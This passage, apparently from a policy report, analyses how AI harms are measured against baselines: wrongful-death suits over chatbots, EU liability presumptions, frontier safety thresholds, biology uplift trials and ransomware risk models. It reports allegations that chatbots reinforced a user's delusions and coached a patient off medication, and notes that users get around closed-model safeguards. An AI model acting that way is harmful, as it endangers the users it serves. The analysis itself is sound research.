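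The 100 messages help OpenAI more against some of the family's claims than others. If a court presumed that Raine would have heeded a better warning, OpenAI could reply that he had received many suggestions to seek help and still died. But the messages are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended the conversations.

No court has decided these questions. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court signed an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026) coordinating *Raine* with other suits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 suits and reports that Murphy paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion to coordinate discussed eight suits,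 five of which involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed.

Lawyers read that ruling differently. Ramakrishnan reads it as holding that the chatbot is a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as open. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about its design features. A court could therefore decide differently when a claim is about the ideas a chatbot expresses.

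The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause. The settlement also covered Google and the two founders of Character.AI. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants settled four other cases. The court therefore never ruled on whether a more careful design would have saved Setzer.

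A social media lawsuit suggests that a jury can separate the harmful part of a product from the rest. Federal law limits a platform's liability for what its users post, so a young plaintiff in California had to show that the platforms' design had harmed her independently of the posts. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her "regardless of any of the content". Meta expects to win on appeal. Design and content will be harder to separate for chatbots, because the company's own model writes the replies.

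### Other missing precautions

Later suits against OpenAI allege different kinds of carelessness, so each needs a different baseline for what would have happened had OpenAI been careful. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, 23 days after he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents say he had no history of mental illness. If so, OpenAI could not use the argument it made against the Raines. His mother says that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her. The baseline is therefore what would have happened if she had been warned, and she can testify about what she would have done.

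The suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, alleges that OpenAI failed to make medication advice off-limits. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her family's claim that ChatGPT planned how she would cut her daily dose to zero over about 25 days. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. Her parents would have to prove that stopping the drug caused her death, because some people with epilepsy die suddenly even while taking their medicine. They would also have to prove that she would have kept taking the drug if ChatGPT had refused to help.

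After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims and their families accused OpenAI of failing to alert the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months earlier and that the company had closed it, but she opened another. The plaintiffs allege that managers overruled a recommendation to contact the police. OpenAI disputes their account of how it made the decision. Even if the allegation is true, the plaintiffs have to show that the police would have acted on an alert and that their action would have prevented an attack eight months later. The contents of the conversations and the police's usual response to similar alerts would be more useful than evidence about how the model works.

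One set of facts can also require two comparisons. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, and their estates sued separately. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, reasoning that the two deaths did not necessarily raise the same question of causation. A safeguard might have prevented the killing but not the suicide, or the reverse.

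OpenAI has also argued that it should not be held responsible for what criminals do with facts. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company used this defense in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In late November 2026, the company was still asking the court to dismiss them. The defense concerns the limits of responsibility, but the facts behind it could also matter for causation. If the gunman could have found the same information just as easily with a search engine, a refusal by ChatGPT might have changed nothing.

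### The European presumptions

The European Union has written its own relaxations of proof into legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems. A claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The directive then tells courts to make certain presumptions:

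| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as the court required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
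| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these is both likely and too difficult to prove |

The last row comes closest to addressing Weil's concern. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as a source of technical complexity, and gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove a causal link. But the claimant must still show that the link is likely, and the company can rebut every presumption. If OpenAI faced such a claim, it could still use a user's earlier illness as evidence.

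The directive imposes liability without fault, but the defect has to cause the damage. The comparison is therefore with a product as safe as people are entitled to expect, rather than with Weil's baseline of a world without the product. If that level of safety matched the reasonable safeguards in the fraud example, the result would be 7, not 10.

Fraud victims could not use the directive, however, because it does not cover purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It may therefore not cover some open-weight models, although a company that builds such a model into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

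The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so no court has yet applied the presumptions to a chatbot. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no equivalent presumptions. A model released earlier could come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies it after that date. The European Commission also proposed a directive for negligence claims, under which courts would in some cases have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claimants alleging negligence must prove that link under each country's own law.

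## Which world an AI model is compared with

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model has to choose its own baseline, whereas a court hearing a claim against the developer takes one from the law. Many developers now call the risk a model adds to the baseline "marginal risk", a term that became common in AI policy through a debate about open-weight models.

Critics of open models warned that the models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, trace such disagreements to studies that examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. They recommend estimating how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or with older technology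 such as web search. They divide this estimate into six steps adapted from computer security.

### Phishing in six steps

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or money. Suppose that firm A's tool is an open-weight model that swindlers use to write them. An analyst following the framework would proceed like this:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst explains how the fraud works, who would commit it and what resources they have. A lone swindler who sends thousands of similar emails needs different help from a state agency that is studying one official.
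2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Swindlers already send phishing emails, and some of them succeed.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. If filters catch phishing emails equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, a model that produces more of the same emails may add little. A model whose emails get past the filters adds more.
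5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk. Email companies might use the same models to build better filters. If those filters stopped half of the 10 frauds that firm A's tool added, the lasting increase would be 5.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as a forecast of how quickly models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

The second step is hard because a world without open models can still contain closed ones. If firm B's tool is closed, it stays in the baseline, so the baseline is 250 frauds and open models have added 10. If firm B's tool is also open, the baseline is 220 and open models have added 40.

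Kapoor and colleagues also allow a comparison with a more restricted release, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers. They warn against assuming that such a release is safe, since users sometimes get around the safeguards on closed models too. If firm A's careful release would have been restricted in this way, the baseline figure of 253 frauds depends on the safeguards working. If the safeguards were useless, there would have been 260 frauds under either release, and open release would have added none.

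### What the earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse of open models, including spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person), voice-cloning scams, disinformation and biological weapons. Six of the seven analyses were incomplete. This did not make them wrong, but by themselves they could not show either that open models had increased the risk or that the increase was small, because a study that leaves out existing defenses is poor evidence for either conclusion.

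Kapoor and colleagues then made preliminary analyses of two misuses. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software security flaws to be low because attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the same models, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would still have better access to the best tools.

That judgment dates from February 2024 and is a poor guide to current models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was revising its safety policy after a system called Astra came close to a critical threshold for hacking. Astra is not an open model, but the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were only months behind closed ones on hacking tasks.

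Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable risk of sexual images faked without the subject's consent, even though people had made such images with Photoshop for years and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Users could train an open model further to depict a specific person, and people with no special skill could then use it. Some of these models ran on a phone, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

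The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it has no step for weighing the added risk against the benefits. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of yet, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

### How the idea spread

Koessler and colleagues cited the framework a few months later when they recommended that risk thresholds refer to the increase in risk. Companies then wrote similar comparisons into their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes these policies in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as most useful where a model creates more risk than a similarly effective existing tool, such as a search engine. The comparison therefore helps determine which dangers a policy covers and how much of each is acceptable.

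Kapoor and colleagues asked how much risk open release added, whereas companies now estimate the added risk of any new model, open or closed. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this approach with that of older safety-critical industries, which usually estimate risk before and after safeguards and compare the result with a fixed limit.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that pre-release tests trigger warnings at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The framework is a joint project of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the AI safety organization Concordia AI.

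The open-weight framework leaves out the risk of losing control of AI systems because it found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. This is reasonable in a document about openness, and a companion framework covers the risk. But someone who reads only the open-weight framework might mistake a small increase in risk from open release for a small total risk.

### Five baselines

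Ziosi and colleagues list four baselines that AI developers use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model. Some policies use a fifth baseline, everything available now.

| Baseline | Question that it suits |
|---|---|
| Human performance | Can an AI system safely take over a task that people do now? |
| A fixed past year | How much have newer tools added to the danger since then? |
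| The developer's previous model | What did this upgrade change? |
| Everything available now | What can people do with this model that they could not do without it? |
| A rival's model | Is this model more dangerous than one that people can already use? |

Human performance is a natural baseline when an AI system replaces people, but often nobody knows which of the old decisions were correct. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose comparing the new process directly with the old one in such cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a test of this idea on contract bid evaluation. In 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower when a person worked with an AI system than when two people worked together. This supports the conclusion that the new process was no less consistent, but it is weaker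 evidence that the process was safe, since two evaluators can agree on a bad decision.

It also matters which people a model is compared with. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argue that AI researchers need to measure human performance more carefully and report their methods in more detail. For misuse, even a careful comparison with experts can mislead, because a model that knows less than a virologist could still greatly help someone who knows nothing about viruses.

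A developer can easily compare a model with its predecessor, because it has both and can give them the same tests. But the result depends on how dangerous the predecessor was. If firm A had already released a version that added 10 frauds, an equally harmful replacement would count as adding none.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga give a world with only 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline. Their post-AI baseline includes the available models that do most to enable the risk. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They recommend that companies name the baseline, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable.

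The boundary between the two types is loose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a baseline of 2023 technology includes it but a baseline of 2021 tools does not.

Firm A's tool and firm B's tool each added 30 frauds on a pre-AI baseline and 10 on a post-AI baseline. Together the tools added only 40 frauds, but the two pre-AI figures add up to 60, so a pre-AI baseline is unsuitable for dividing the 40 between the firms.

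Post-AI figures do add up to 40 if each firm's baseline includes only the tools released before its own. The firm that releases first is then responsible for 30 frauds and the second for 10. But the tools are equally dangerous, so the difference comes from the order of release. A firm could make its tool look safer by releasing it after its rival's.

### What the companies' policies compare

Most companies' policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Their baselines for weapons and other catastrophic misuse differ:

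| Company | What the company compares its model with | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026, for biological and chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 | Pre-AI |
| Anthropic, 2025, for risk before safeguards | The world of 2023 | Pre-AI |
| Amazon, 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Post-AI |
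| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Post-AI |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most specific wording. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. The framework compares two novices today, one of whom has only the older tools, not today with 2021. Its baseline is therefore closer to the 220 in the fraud example than to last year's count of 200.

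Other parts of the same document use different baselines. It compares AI systems that speed up AI research with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. For hacking, the High level covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to larger operations, but the definition includes no year. Read literally, it would exempt a model if an earlier one had already removed the bottleneck. OpenAI limits the problem by listing abilities that would count, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A tester can check for those abilities without knowing what other models can do.

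OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in 2026 to meet its legal obligations, repeats the 2021 wording in the second of its three levels for weapons. The first level covers models with a "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, but gives no year for the comparison. If search engines answer questions with AI, a model could fit both descriptions, because it could have little advantage over today's search engines and still be far more helpful than the tools of 2021.

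The 2021 baseline may also change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is replacing the framework because its models are approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, many of which date from 2023.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* uses the word "uplift", which means how much better people do at a task with a model than a comparison group does with its own tools. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could give people material uplift beyond public research or existing tools. The phrase "existing tools" has no date, so it could include other companies' models. As AI models become ordinary tools, a baseline that once contained only search engines and textbooks becomes a post-AI baseline, even if the policy's text stays the same. Such comparisons are common. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety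 Thresholds* (2025) found that most published thresholds for biological threats are slight variations on a comparison with "other available resources".

Microsoft's policy is clearer about its baseline, which includes currently available open-weight models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This makes sense for estimating the effect of one release, because attackers can download those models. It also means that another developer can raise Microsoft's baseline at any time by publishing a stronger open-weight model. Several companies go further and may relax their own safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker protection.

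### Meta's but-for test

In its 2025 policy, Meta set thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Williams and colleagues explain that a model reached the critical threshold only if the attack would not happen without "this particular model". This standard applies the but-for test to an attack that has not happened.

The test has the same weakness here as it did for the merging fires in *Kingston*. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither uniquely enables it, so both developers could conclude that their models are below the threshold.

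The thresholds in Meta's 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such an attack. This wording avoids the problem because two models can both contribute substantially. It resembles the jury instruction in *Anderson* and has the same drawback, because "substantial" leaves unclear how large a contribution has to be.

For weapons, Meta measures a model's contribution by uplift. This makes the test more precise, but only after Meta has chosen which tools the comparison group may use.

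### Baselines in law

Companies write their policies partly to comply with legislation such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a biological weapons attack. "Materially contribute" is a weaker requirement than a but-for test, so a developer could not exclude a risk merely because another model might also have made the attack possible.

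The law also excludes the risk from a model's answer if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of general-purpose AI model that underlies chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website as the baseline, but not a competitor's chatbot.

This resembles a pre-AI baseline, but it has no fixed year. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the exclusion might then cover the same instructions from every later model. A court could avoid that result by looking at where the information originated. The exclusion also applies only to information, and a model can give help that may not exist in any public source, such as working out why a particular experiment failed.

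New York's RAISE Act now uses California's language, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to tort law. Harm that a person caused using a model counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The last condition used a careful release as the baseline, so in the fraud example it would have excluded the 3 frauds that even a careful release would have added.

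The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, gives developers more freedom. Under one measure, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk and explain how they use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether a company may calculate the risk relative to competitors' models.

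They think the code allows a comparison with open models for security, which includes protecting a model's parameters from theft. This comparison makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free to download, so protecting the weaker model more heavily would prevent little harm. The comparison would be harder to defend if the two models had different strengths, because the stolen one might still be better at something dangerous.

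### The rail rule

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system, such as railway signals, to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues cite it as evidence that comparing risks is an established practice outside AI.

However, new signals usually replace the old ones, so if they are no more dangerous, passengers face no more risk than before. A new AI model is usually used alongside existing ones. Firm A's tool is as dangerous as firm B's, since either one alone would have led to 250 frauds. Firm A's tool would therefore pass a rule that compared the two tools with each other, even though its release raised the number of frauds to 260.

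For the rule to work as it does on a railway, a regulator would have to compare the country with both tools to the country with only firm B's tool. Firm A's tool fails that comparison because the total is 260 with both tools and 250 with firm B's alone. It would pass only if it replaced enough use of firm B's tool, or prevented enough other frauds, to keep the total from rising.

### For and against a fixed year

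The main advantage of a fixed year is that the baseline doesn't drift. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI research by causing an improvement equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeping up that speed for several months. If research became 1.5 times faster every year, a comparison with the previous year would always give 1.5 and never show a fivefold increase. Compared with 2024, research would be more than five times faster after four years, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.06. A fixed year also stops a company's result from depending on what its rivals have released, which could let many small increases go unnoticed.

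The world of a past year becomes harder to reconstruct as time passes. To apply OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, a researcher would ideally give one group of volunteers the model and another group the tools of 2021. The researcher can block chatbots, but cannot easily restore the web as it was or remove what the volunteers have since learned from AI. If that knowledge helps the comparison group, the experiment will understate how much the model adds to what people could do in 2021.

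The Frontier Model Forum makes a related objection, that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Defenses change too. A model might write phishing emails that would have fooled most spam filters in 2021 but that current filters catch. It would look dangerous against 2021 filters, even though it would add few frauds now. A 2021 baseline can also understate harm. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since then, the same advice from a model could lead to more harm today than it would have in 2021.

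The forum also warns that a company with a fixed baseline could fall behind less careful competitors, and that few companies could maintain one without a common standard. These concerns may justify a different decision about release, but they do not make the fixed baseline a less accurate way to measure what a company's model adds.

The objection about defenses is easier to answer. A company can hold attackers' AI tools fixed at an earlier year while using today's defenses, equipment and population, which corresponds to the baseline of 220 frauds rather than 200. This still requires some reconstruction, but the result no longer mixes the effect of AI with the effects of other changes.

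A company can also use more than one baseline. Firm A could report both the 30 and the 10, using the same tests of its own tool for both figures but different comparison groups.

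## Measuring the difference a technology makes

Firm A can test its own tool, but it can only estimate what swindlers would do without the tool. It could base the estimate on an experiment, on a model that breaks frauds into steps, or on records of what people did without the tool.

### The control group is the baseline

In a randomized uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to a group that may use an AI model or a control group that may not, then give both groups the same task. Random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and motivation on average. If the difference in their results is too large to be luck, the model probably caused it.

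The result depends on what the control group is allowed to use. In the fraud example, a control group of volunteers with only a search engine represents the world with 220 frauds, while one that also has firm B's tool represents the world with 250. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity being estimated.

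Comparing a new model with an existing one takes a much larger trial than comparing it with a search engine. Suppose 10% of volunteers succeed at a task with a search engine, 18% with last year's model and 20% with the new one. Researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 20% at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 6,000 in each group for the difference between 18% and 20%. A pre-AI baseline is therefore cheaper to use, even when a post-AI one would suit the decision better.

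Keeping AI away from a control group is also hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that volunteers can use commercial chatbots after hours. Suppose 10% of people succeed with a search engine alone and 20% succeed with the new model. If a quarter of the search-engine group secretly used the model, that group's success rate would rise to 12.5%, and the measured difference would fall from 10 percentage points to 7.5.

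Researchers can detect this problem with computer logs and exit surveys, or by comparing control groups from different years. If people with only a search engine do much better at a task in 2026 than similar people did in 2025, the search results may now include AI output.

### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that modeled stages in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had internet access, but AI models were blocked.

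Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Other results suggested a benefit. The group with the models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

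Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32 because it also used results from tasks that more people had completed. This is reasonable if AI's benefit on one task predicts its benefit on another. But the participants' conversations suggested that the AI was much more useful for some tasks than for others, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so the evidence for a modest benefit is suggestive at best.

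Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people based on what they did after random assignment. If having no AI made some people give up, for example, the remaining control group would be unusually determined.

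Contamination was probably small. Four people in the control group reported occasionally using AI to study, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

### What a small difference can show

The trial did not rule out that the models made a difference. So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the result would not have been statistically significant even if eight people with the models had succeeded instead of four.

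The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is evidence against a tripling of success on a typical task, at least for novices who had eight weeks and the models of mid-2025. That limit doesn't apply to the much stronger models released since, or to experts who need help with only one difficult step. The trial also can't measure how much more a new model helps than an older one, because nobody in the control group had a model.

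A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger difference on computer-based biology problems. It compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, each worked in one randomly assigned condition, usually on a single task. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

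| Outcome | People | Ratio of results with AI to results without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: completing all three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues: success on a typical laboratory task, from the statistical model | 153 | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on computer-based tasks | 57 | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

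Both control groups had internet access without AI, so the baseline does not explain the gap between 1.42 and 4.16. The difference in tasks probably explains much of it. A model can answer a written question, but it can't supply the manual skill a beginner lacks. The larger figure is therefore the better guide to whether AI helps people plan an experiment, and the smaller to whether it helps them carry one out.

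Zhang and colleagues' baseline varied by task. For one set of problems, they gave all participants the published paper that described the key method. This helped the control group too, so it probably reduced the measured effect of AI. On another test, a few participants found the exact questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may understate what they could do with more time.

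The AI models often did better alone than novices did when using them. The trial therefore measured how much these novices gained from the models, which may be less than a practiced user would gain. If people become better at using AI, the same model could produce more uplift later.

Company trials have been smaller. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants, and that Anthropic's trials influenced its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. A trial with ten participants can detect a large effect, but a null result from so few people provides little reassurance.

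### Building an estimate from steps

Researchers can't ask volunteers to attack real companies, and a trial can't measure a model that does not exist yet. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research organization SaferAI, offers another way to compare a world with AI to one without it. The researchers choose a specific scenario, with one type of attacker, target and method, and calculate

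*yearly risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

They then divide the attack into steps that must all succeed, estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, and multiply these chances together. Small improvements at every step can therefore produce a large overall improvement. If AI raises the chance of each step in a five-step attack from 80% to 90%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 33% to 59%.

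The researchers first make these estimates for attackers without AI. To estimate the same numbers for attackers with AI, they show experts a task from a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. They ask what each number would be if attackers had a model that could reliably do this task but nothing harder. The experts give a best guess and a range. A computer then draws values from those ranges many thousands of times to find the spread of possible totals.

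Narrow questions about each step of an attack are easier to answer, and the answers show where AI helps most. But a list of steps leaves out any route the researchers did not think of, whereas an expert asked whether a gang could get into a company's network can consider every route.

### Ransomware against small businesses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a skilled gang steals and encrypts a small company's data, then demands a ransom. The baseline uses statistics mostly from the previous two or three years, and assumes that few criminals were getting much help from AI at the time.

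Even that baseline is uncertain, because gangs do not report their failed attacks. Three ways of estimating how many attacks a gang attempts each year gave 150, 350 and 400. Murray and colleagues chose 200, with a plausible range from 75 to 500. Choosing 400 instead would have doubled the baseline risk.

The most detailed published figures for the world with AI come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers instructed to answer as five different security specialists. The right-hand column below combines these simulated specialists' most likely values by multiplication, as the published baseline does.

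| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million |
| Yearly risk | $102 million | $258 million |

On these figures, AI adds $156 million a year. Murray and colleagues' own simulation gives a most likely total of $103 million with AI, only $1 million more than the $102 million estimated without it. That difference doesn't measure what AI adds, because the two totals were calculated differently. The $102 million is a product of single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose middle 90% runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

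Neither increase is a reliable forecast. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values in this way is statistically unsound, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their own comparisons divide the average simulated risk with AI by the average simulated baseline. The $103 million can also fairly be compared with $196 million, the same simulation's result for a future AI able to do every task in the two benchmarks they used.

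Nine human experts also estimated this scenario. They predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

### Signs of a bad estimate

One way to test a baseline is to put mistakes into it and see whether a reviewer notices. The SaferAI researchers changed three of 12 probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave all 12 to a cybersecurity expert to review. They raised one probability from 50% to 85%, raised another from 70% to 90%, and lowered the third from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three.

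This is encouraging but weak evidence. There was only one reviewer, and the researchers had told him that some values might be false. He called the first false value "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, and he thought the second was a little high too. A reviewer who was not expecting errors might have accepted both. Because the model multiplies probabilities, those two values alone would have made the estimated risk 2.2 times as large. His agreement with the original values also does not prove they were right.

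Another check is to compare the baseline with an outside total. If every criminal in the ransomware trade earned as much as the gangs in the model, together they would collect about $600 million a year. Reported ransom payments in 2024 came to $813 million. The figures are close enough to suggest that the baseline is not wildly wrong, although errors in its parts could cancel out.

A strange result can also reveal a mismatch. In two of the nine scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the estimated risk was lower with current AI than without it. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. AI tools can have these effects, but a skilled attacker can stop using a tool that doesn't help.

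The second reason Murray and colleagues identified is that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. For example, suppose that without AI an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $31 million, so the average is $4 million. If an expert estimates the cost with AI at between $1 million and $3 million, the average seems to fall by about half because the expert has forgotten the rare disaster, even though the most likely cost has risen. To catch this, researchers could ask the same experts to estimate the world without AI as well. If their answers differ from the baseline, part of the apparent effect of AI comes from the change of estimator.

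The models also hold defenses constant and treat the factors as independent. But more profitable attacks would attract more criminals, which would make the models' estimates of AI's effect too low. Heavier losses would also lead companies to spend more on security, which would make the estimates too high.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes comparing predictions with what happens later. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the researchers should look for the mistake. But for cybercrime, this comparison would reveal only very large errors. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the policy research center GovAI, concludes that the data are too incomplete to directly show an increase from AI, because many victims never report their losses and definitions of crime keep changing.

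### Driverless cars and human drivers

Road crashes leave better records. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports on an analysis by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

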